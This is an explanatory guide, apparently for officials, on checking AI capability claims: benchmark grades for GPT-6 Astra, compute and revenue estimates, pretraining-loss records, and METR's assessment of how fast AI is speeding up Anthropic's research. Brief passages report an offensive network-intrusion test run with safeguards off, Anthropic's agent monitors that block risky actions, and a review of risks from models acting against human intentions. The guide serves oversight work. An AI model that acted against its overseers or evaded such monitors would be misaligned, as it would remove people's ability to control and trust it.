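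During the first week, the analyst can find out whether customers have access to the version that the company tested, who paid for the tests, and who could see the answers. That week is also the time to ask the company how many versions and attempts it tried. Some problems come to light quickly, as when LM Arena published its statement about Llama 4 within days of the release.

Outside testers may have published results by the end of the first month, and the analyst should correct any briefing that those results contradict. Many claims take longer to check. Epoch AI's result for o3 came four months after OpenAI's announcement, and AISI published the results of its hardest network test of GPT-6 Astra more than two months after that model appeared. Until a claim is checked, the analyst should keep its original grade, however often the press has repeated it, and set a date to review it.

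### GPT-6 Astra, claim by claim

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appeared in September 2026. The first claim below comes from OpenAI's announcement, and the others are statements an official might have heard about the model by December.

| Claim | Best evidence | Grade | What a briefing can say |
|---|---|---|---|
| It scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize's own test | B | True with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models; 62.7% with the standard one |
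| It can break into a well-defended network unaided | AISI's simulation | B | True of a simulated network with the model's safeguards off; success against real networks is unknown |
| It can do a week of skilled work | METR's time-horizon estimate | B | It succeeds about half the time at well-defined technical tasks of roughly that length |
| It makes OpenAI's researchers much faster | OpenAI's internal records | D | Attribute any figure to OpenAI |
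| It is the most capable model OpenAI has | OpenAI's word | D | It was OpenAI's leading public model when it appeared |
| It is artificial general intelligence | None that would settle it, because definitions differ | E | Nothing, unless the speaker gives a definition that someone can test |

These grades reflect the evidence available in December. METR published its estimate on 20 November and AISI its result on 1 December, so a September briefing could not have cited either.

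The claim that GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's most capable model is the most likely to go out of date without anyone outside the company noticing. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and the December statement on cryptography confirmed that the company had been testing unreleased models in recent months. A briefing that treated GPT-6 Astra as the limit of what OpenAI could build would have been wrong by November at the latest.

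## Tracking computing power, money and other inputs

A company can keep a new model secret more easily than it can hide the data centre used to train it. Analysts therefore watch the inputs to AI development, some of which become visible long before the models they produce. The errors and lead times below are approximate.

| Input | Main evidence | Typical error | Lead over the model's release |
|---|---|---|---|
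| Data centres and power | Permits, utility filings, satellite images | Up to a factor of two in the number of chips | One to three years |
| Chip supply | Chipmakers' accounts, customs data | About a third for total sales, much more for one buyer | Six months to two years |
| Research spending | Company accounts, leaks | Small for audited totals, large for the share spent on AI | Months to two years |
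| Research staff | Professional profiles, job adverts | Misses contractors and people without public profiles | About a year |
| Training compute | Chips and time, or model size and data | A factor of 3 to 30 | Often none, because estimates follow release |
| Pretraining loss | The company's own tests | Small within one series, but series differ between companies | Weeks to months, if the company publishes it |
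| Revenue | Company accounts, leaks | 40% or more if accounting methods differ | None |

### From a building permit to a number of chips

Permits and utility filings often state how much electricity a site may draw, and satellite images show how far construction has progressed. Epoch AI uses these sources to track large AI sites. It also estimates their power from the cooling equipment visible in the images, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat.

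Suppose a permit allows a site 100 megawatts. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and network. If cooling and other overheads add 20%, the site can run about:

100,000 / (1.4 × 1.2) ≈ 60,000 chips

If the owner has filled only two-thirds of the building, the figure is 40,000. Satellite images rarely show how full a building is or which generation of chips it contains. They also can't show whether a company is using the chips to train a model or serve customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate their computing power, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation.

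Official electricity statistics are less useful for following AI. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, but that figure includes electricity used for ordinary websites and office software.

### Chip sales and exports

Analysts estimate how many chips reach the market by dividing a chipmaker's sales by an average price. Quarterly AI hardware sales of $30 billion imply a million chips at an average price of $30,000, but only 750,000 at $40,000. This method misses chips that a company designs for its own use, as Google does.

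Customs data can help track where chips go. Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, publishes monthly export figures by destination. But the product categories mix AI servers with other equipment, and shipments may be sent on to another country. A jump in exports to one country could mean new data centres there or resale to a country subject to US export controls.

The announcement of a new chip gives the longest warning, but large numbers arrive much later. Nvidia has announced its Rubin Ultra systems for 2027, but Nesov, a commentator on the forum LessWrong, expects customers to install only a fraction of them in 2028 and most in 2029. An official who treated the announced date as the date of new capability could be two years early.

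### From chips to training compute

Training compute is the number of chips, multiplied by each chip's peak speed, the share of that speed it achieves in practice (utilisation) and the length of the training run in seconds. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at the 16-bit precision often used for training. If a company used the whole site above for one training run of two to three months, the low and high cases might be:

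| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Peak calculations per second, per chip | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ |
| Utilisation | 30% | 45% |
| Length of run | 60 days (5.18 million seconds) | 100 days (8.64 million seconds) |
| Training compute | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |

The high case is almost four times the low one, although no single assumption differs by more than a factor of 1.7. The range includes 10²⁶, the threshold in some US state laws. If the company trained at 8-bit precision, the chips' peak speed would double, and so could the total.

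Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, to check the method. It reported 30.84 million H100 chip-hours and utilisation of 38–43%, which gives 4.2–4.7 × 10²⁵ calculations. Meta's own total was 3.8 × 10²⁵. A common shortcut is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. For Llama's 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, this also gives 3.8 × 10²⁵.

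Outsiders rarely have such good data now that the leading companies disclose so little. Epoch AI labels an estimate in its database "confident" if it expects the estimate to be within a factor of 3 of the truth, "likely" if within a factor of 10, and "speculative" if within a factor of about 30.

The errors may also lean toward overestimates. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December that people tend to overestimate the compute behind its models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's disclosures, McCandlish put most of the Claude models released in 2026 below 10²⁶ calculations, and many far below. These included models that led the field when they were released. The claim gets a D on the scale for company announcements because outsiders can't check it, but it is a good reason not to infer a model's training compute from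 its abilities.

### Research spending and staff

Multiplying chip-hours by the hourly rental price of a chip gives a rough cost for a training run. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd put the rental price of an H100 at around $2 an hour in spring 2026. The training run in the example uses between 58 and 144 million chip-hours, so it would cost roughly $115–290 million.

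The final training run is only part of what a company spends on a model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, of which about $5 billion went on research and development. Most of the $5 billion paid for experiments and other research rather than the final training runs of released models.

Higher spending does not always buy more computing power. Todd found that the price of compute had historically fallen by about 30% a year but rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. A company whose budget grew by 30% over those months could rent only as many chips as before.

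Analysts estimate the size of a company's research staff from professional profiles and job adverts. A burst of hiring in chip design or robotics can reveal a company's plans before it has anything to announce. Headcount becomes a weaker guide to research effort as AI does more of the work.

### Revenue

Todd considers revenue the hardest measure of AI progress to game, because customers pay only for what they find useful. The combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at an annualized rate of eightfold.

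Companies' combined revenue can grow at an increasing rate even if no single company's growth rate rises. Suppose one company has revenue of $90 million that grows 3.5-fold every year, and another has $10 million that grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company becomes a larger part of the total. Todd thinks something similar happened as Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year, caught up with OpenAI, which was growing three- to fourfold.

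Annualised figures also need care. Todd reports that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81 times in the first quarter of 2026. This means revenue tripled in three months, and tripling every quarter for a year would multiply it by 81 (3⁴). Todd doubts that Anthropic could keep up that pace.

Reported revenue can depend heavily on the accounting method. In September 2026, many outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion. At the end of November the figure was about $50 billion, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). A chart of both figures would have shown a 29% fall in two months, when revenue had hardly changed. Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) explained that the higher figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. If a customer pays a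 cloud company $100 to use an OpenAI model and OpenAI receives $25, that method records $100, while the other records only the $25. An official comparing OpenAI with Anthropic should use the same method for both.

Even if OpenAI's revenue were measured consistently, two flat months would be weak evidence about what its models can do. Prices, competition and a shortage of chips all affect sales, and an unreleased model brings in no customer revenue.

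### Share prices

Share prices are an even worse guide. On 5 November 2026, the Nasdaq Composite, a US share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5%. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

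AI did not become less capable in those months; GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in November. A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, and earnings can fall short even while the technology improves, for instance because competition lowers prices or data centres cost too much.

The fall in the share price could still affect future capability. If lenders and shareholders stop paying for data centres, companies will have fewer chips in two or three years than they had planned. An analyst can check whether this is happening by looking for cancelled orders and halted construction, which are much better evidence than the share price.

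### Algorithmic progress

Two companies with the same chips can produce very different models if one has better methods. Algorithmic progress means improvements that let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If a new method halves the compute needed, a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ calculations can produce what used to take 10²⁶. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, says such improvements have been so rapid that total training compute is now a much worse indicator of a model's ability than pretraining loss. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and later training stages all need it.

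No single number is enough to describe algorithmic progress, because some methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ calculations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A researcher who tested it only at the smaller scale would think it barely useful. When a company reports an efficiency gain, officials should therefore ask at what scale it measured the gain.

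### OpenAI's pretraining-loss record

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. To measure the loss, testers give the model text it has not seen and record the probability p it assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p, so better predictions give a lower number.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the loss (lower is better) of its models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904 and GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761, while an unreleased model from November reached 0.732. If these are natural logarithms per token, GPT-4o typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40% (e^−0.904), and GPT-6.2 Astra about 47%. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that companies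 should use the measure to compare models and inform shared safety standards, although publishing it would show competitors where OpenAI stood.

METR's researchers fitted two connected straight lines to the 13 models in the record, leaving out the unreleased one. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra would have taken six and a half years at the earlier pace, compared with 11 months at the later one. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to model size, data and compute, would suggest a slowdown.

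The estimate of seven times is imprecise because the later trend line covers only about nine months. METR's range is roughly four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI admits the test's sample is small. It also notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI also may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, which came with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would have hidden some of the earlier progress and made the later acceleration look larger. But it could not explain why loss fell so fast in 2026, two years after the change.

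### Why faster-falling loss does not mean equally faster progress

Neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's own index shows a matching break in early 2026. METR would have expected one, because it thinks loss is probably related to at least some aspects of intelligence. So the seven-fold figure doesn't mean that useful abilities are growing seven times as fast.

Loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. The OpenAI models below show how much this omission matters. Their capability scores come from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which differs from the public one.

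| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. An official who ranked models by loss would have placed GPT-4.5 above the far more capable o3.

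Loss also leaves out the gains from using more computing power when a model runs. Epoch AI found that an earlier acceleration in capabilities began around the time companies expanded both this use of computing power and reinforcement learning. One of its four measures, based on the programming test WeirdML, showed no acceleration. That test allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, so models have little room to benefit from these changes. In a note published on 5 December, METR researchers suggested that differences in how well models use longer outputs might explain why loss and the capability indices give different results. METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

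Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much open-weight models progress without any improvement in loss. Among reasoning models with the same loss, capability rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35–75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the best closed models. If it does, an analyst who tracked only loss would miss about half of the progress.

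### Why OpenAI's loss fell so fast

The break in OpenAI's record might mean that AI has begun to speed up AI research, but it also has a more ordinary explanation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. Once OpenAI had fixed its problems, it could apply all the improvements it had saved up and use far more computing power within a few months.

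Anthropic's record, which Kaplan published on 4 December, gives this explanation some support. Its loss had kept falling before 2026, and METR finds that the decline also seems to have sped up in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's did. Among released models, loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, the lowest so far. Anthropic's best unreleased model reached 0.225 in November. Counting that model, loss has fallen about twice as fast since April as over the three years before, although this compares an unreleased model with released ones. The two companies used different test data, so their losses can't be compared directly.

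If OpenAI was mainly catching up, its loss should soon start to fall more slowly. If it keeps falling at the 2026 pace through 2027, two years of saved-up research will no longer be enough to explain the decline.

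## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

OpenAI's loss may have fallen because AI now speeds up AI research, or only because OpenAI caught up. Analysts can't tell which from loss records, so they look for more direct evidence inside the companies.

Officials need that evidence because it could warn them of a sudden change. If better models help researchers build the next models sooner, and those models help even more, progress can speed up inside a company before it shows in any new product. If a ministry reviews hospital defences once a year and the pace of progress doubles, each review will have to cover what used to be two years of change.

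The effect could also be modest. IFP, a US think tank, accepts that companies are automating more of their research, but notes that even full automation might only maintain the current rate of progress.

Public debate often mixes up four quantities:

| Quantity | What it measures | Figure for Anthropic in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code | How much of the new code AI wrote | More than 80% in May |
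| Researcher uplift | The factor by which AI increases what a researcher gets done | Estimates from about 1.5 to 4 for the spring |
| AI research acceleration | How fast the company's models improve, compared with an earlier period | About 2 in October |
| AI's part in the acceleration | The share of the speed-up that AI caused | About 80% in October, as a guess |

The two 80% figures are unrelated. All four rows are about one company, so they can't show how fast OpenAI or Google is moving.

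### Eight times more code

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. (Merging means adding finished code to the company's shared software.) Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024. Claude's share of merged code was a low single-digit percentage before Anthropic launched its programming tool, Claude Code, in February 2025.

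Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Coding is also only part of research. Researchers have to choose which experiments to run, wait for the results and work out what they mean. Suppose coding used to take half of their time and AI makes it eight times faster. The old mix of work then goes faster by a factor of:

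1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8) = 1.78

Even if coding took no time, the factor would only reach 2. The parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already encountered this limit, because Claude now produces code faster than people can review it.

### The argument for more than two

The figure of 1.78 depends on researchers keeping the same mix of work. With that mix, they would have produced 1.78 times as much code as before. Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much, so they must have changed their mix of work, presumably because the extra code was worth having.

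Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's original time-horizon paper, built an argument on this in July 2026. It uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function, for combining two inputs:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before they had AI. Kwa set it at one half, roughly the median view of the people Kwa consulted. If researchers produce eight times as much code and the same amount of other work, research output grows by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

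Kwa then varied how easily code can substitute for other work. If extra code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers will shift time away from coding, and the eightfold rise requires AI to make each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. If code is a good substitute, they will spend 83% of their time on it, and a 4.8-fold gain per hour is enough. The estimated uplift changes little between these cases, from 2.75 to 2.91.

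It is more sensitive to β. If coding took up a third of researchers' time, the formula gives 8^(1/3), which is exactly 2.

A larger doubt is whether a line of code is as useful as it was before. If AI mostly speeds up unimportant code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also write more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, though that figure is very uncertain. Correcting for this lowers the growth in code from 8 times to 4.4 times, and the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. Staff may also write code of little value because it now takes less effort, or because they enjoy it. One reader of Kwa's post suggested that a team might test many more ideas and still find good ones about as often as before.

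The uplift could also be higher, because Kwa assumed that AI gives no help outside coding. A gain of 1.3 times on the other work would raise the figure from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree with it. An uplift above 2 is plausible on this evidence, but wordier code alone could bring it down to about 2.

### What a fourfold gain would mean

Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

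Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticised the way the company had first reported the result. Redwood, a group that works on AI safety, complained that Anthropic had published almost nothing about how it ran the survey, what "productivity" meant or how far the company believed the answer. (Anthropic has since published more.) The word matters because a "fourfold gain" could mean any of these:

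- AI helps as much as if every employee worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking.
- AI helps as much as having four times as many employees, which is worth much less because people get in each other's way.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, although some of it was work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand.

Redwood's best guess for the first of these was about 1.55, with low confidence. Its post also explains how to get from there to the speed of a company's progress. Experiments need computing power as well as people, so Redwood takes the speed of research to be labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. It assumes that research on better methods drives two-thirds of AI progress, while larger training runs drive the rest. With compute unchanged, the formula gives:

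| Researcher uplift | Speed of research | Speed of overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Redwood's guess) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 (Kwa's estimate) | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 4 (Anthropic's poll) | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

Redwood considers labour exponents between 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. With those values, a fourfold uplift could speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.3 to 2.1.

Anthropic had estimated that doubling its overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40, while Redwood's formula requires only about 5. A regulator who accepted Anthropic's estimate would therefore expect the warning to come much later.

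In a review published in May, METR made similar criticisms of an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR found that the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. People are also poor judges of their own speed. Developers in METR's early-2025 trial believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about as much.

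METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's argument. Officials can likewise assess a company's conclusion separately from the argument for it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

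The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR measured the speed of Anthropic's progress directly instead of inferring it from code or surveys.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked on the estimate for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked that member's work.

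According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR received the unreleased models' test scores and the date most employees could start using each one. The dates let METR put these models on the same timeline as public ones. METR neither asked for nor received access to try the models itself.

In METR's main measurement, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the test tasks were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

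The estimate dropped to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the same pace. Newer, unreleased models stayed on the faster trend, which makes a lasting change more likely. They may also partly explain why Epoch AI's public data had shown no recent speed-up as of August.

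Most of the METR team concluded from all the evidence that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. The team said that a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. Nobody knows how far this estimate applies to open-ended work.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October. If the 80% is a simple share of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to about 1.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

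Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI was speeding up research. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff estimated their personal speed-up at about 12 times on average. METR rightly treated those polls as very loose evidence, since a 12-fold personal speed-up would make overall progress about 2.9 times faster under Redwood's formula.

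The acceleration so far has come mainly from AI helping people. In June, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. By October, AI still could not independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs that it soon might. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

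The strongest challenge to the 80% concerns the computing power used for experiments, which is separate from the training compute that METR had ruled out. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get more done has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power, and that counting this cuts AI's share to below half. For example, in Redwood's formula, doubling both effective labour and experimental compute makes research twice as fast, but doubling effective labour alone makes it only 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast.

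This is partly a dispute about what "caused" means. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, one could also credit AI with the speedup from that compute. The difference matters to regulators because, if Tadepalli is right, limits on experimental compute could slow the company down. But Tadepalli's argument rests on what Anthropic had an incentive to do, and outsiders don't know how much experimental compute the company added.

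### What the public could not see

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say where a redaction mattered and list the kinds of evidence involved, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. It wrote that readers therefore had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

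Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, who oversees the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

The finding that Anthropic has sped up rates a C on the scale for company announcements, because outsiders have seen evidence that is not public. METR acknowledged that companies might give it less access in future because it criticises redactions.

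METR's estimate could be wrong in either direction. The true acceleration could be higher if AI is closer to automating research than METR could tell. It could be lower if Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, or if causes other than AI temporarily sped it up. Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming saturated.

### A threshold of two

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. In April 2026, the company described the test as whether AI had caused a sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress, and said it was well short of that.

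In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR had read the private version. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

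The public sentence was true, but an official reading it could easily have assumed a figure of 1.3. When a company reports only whether it is above or below a threshold, officials can ask for its central estimate and range.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded from the November assessment that Anthropic had crossed it. Whether it has depends partly on whether all of the acceleration counts or only the part due to AI. METR's central estimate reaches 2 for the whole acceleration, but is about 1.8 for AI's part.

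On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. The policy applies if the company observes or expects such an acceleration. Anthropic said it was relying on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The filing therefore leaves open whether the company had already met the threshold when it published the August report, but officials can now treat the threshold as met without first settling the difference between 1.8 and 2.

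Faster progress also weakens an earlier reassurance. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against human intentions. The METR researchers thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. The faster those capabilities grow, the sooner that reason will no longer apply. The review was also much less extensive than the November assessment. The researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

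### The measurements Anthropic proposed

In September, Anthropic proposed three measurements that every frontier company could publish: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

For the first, Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to fully autonomous work. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from its work records and internal messages in July and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated each kind on the scale. By August, AI led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

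A rise from 1% to 26% in six months is striking, but it doesn't measure how much faster the research went. AI could lead a quarter of the work and still save little time if people were waiting for experiments to finish. Claude also rated its own role, so a regulator would want people to check a sample of the ratings.

On oversight, Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August. Its monitoring system blocked about one action in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people reviewed about 50 of the most serious. These figures measure how much checking takes place but not how many harmful actions the monitors missed.

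Anthropic's compute figures covered a single week in July. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Nobody outside the company has verified its figures so far. METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the work midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

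### What a regulator could ask every developer

Anthropic's three measurements leave out the speed of progress, which is what METR went in to estimate. A regulator could add it, and could define every item in the same way for all companies:

| What to report each quarter | What would make the answers comparable |
|---|---|
| Speed of progress | Scores for all models in wide internal use, on shared tests, dated by when most staff got access |
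| Researcher uplift | One agreed question, with the number of people who answered and the spread of their answers |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on coding, reviewing code and planning experiments, compared with 2024 |
| Work that AI leads | Tasks sampled by outsiders, with people checking some of the ratings |
| Experimental compute | The total for the whole quarter, separate from training runs and customer use |
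| Other possible causes | Research headcount and major changes in method |
| Internal lead | The gap in capability and time between the best internal model and the best public one |

Several of these would help settle the disagreements above. Data on how researchers spend their time would show whether they had moved away from coding, which is an input Kwa's model requires. Figures for experimental compute would test Tadepalli's argument. With the same scores from several companies, an analyst could see whether the acceleration is limited to Anthropic.

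IFP proposes a similar but longer list, and reports that US law requires companies to publish almost none of it. It would keep publication of most of these technical measurements voluntary, and legally require companies to publish only information about risk management, incidents and the rules they set for their models' behaviour. It also suggests that companies could give some sensitive material only to the government. This would address Anthropic's stated reason for its redactions, because a confidential report to a regulator need not help a competitor. A regulator could require such a report only if it had the legal power to do so.

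## Finding out what AI does in real work and real incidents

Evidence from inside AI companies is a poor guide to what AI does elsewhere. Anthropic's researchers use the newest models before anyone else and have reorganized their work around them, while hospitals and tax offices have done neither.

Benchmark scores are also limited evidence of what AI can do in real work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks often compare new models with older ones instead of with people. Unlike most benchmarks, a real job also requires the model to find out what the task involves and somebody to check the result.

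Other kinds of evidence come closer to practical effects:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled trials | Whether AI changed the speed or quality of particular people's work | The effect of newer models, or on people who refuse to work without AI |
| Blind grading of real tasks | Whether finished work is good enough to use | How much time a person saves by correcting it |
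| Usage data | How many people use a tool, and how often | Whether it did them any good |
| Surveys | What people do, expect and struggle with | How much faster they really are |
| Labour statistics | Changes in jobs, pay and hours | Whether AI caused them |
| Incident records | How AI has failed or helped someone do harm | How often this happens, unless someone also counts the uses |

### METR's trials with software developers

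METR paid experienced programmers to work on their own open-source projects. The programmers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. This should make the two groups of tasks about equally hard, so a clear difference in average time is probably due to AI.

In the first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them faster. METR began a second trial that August with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results in February:

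| Trial | Time per task with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up by then, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

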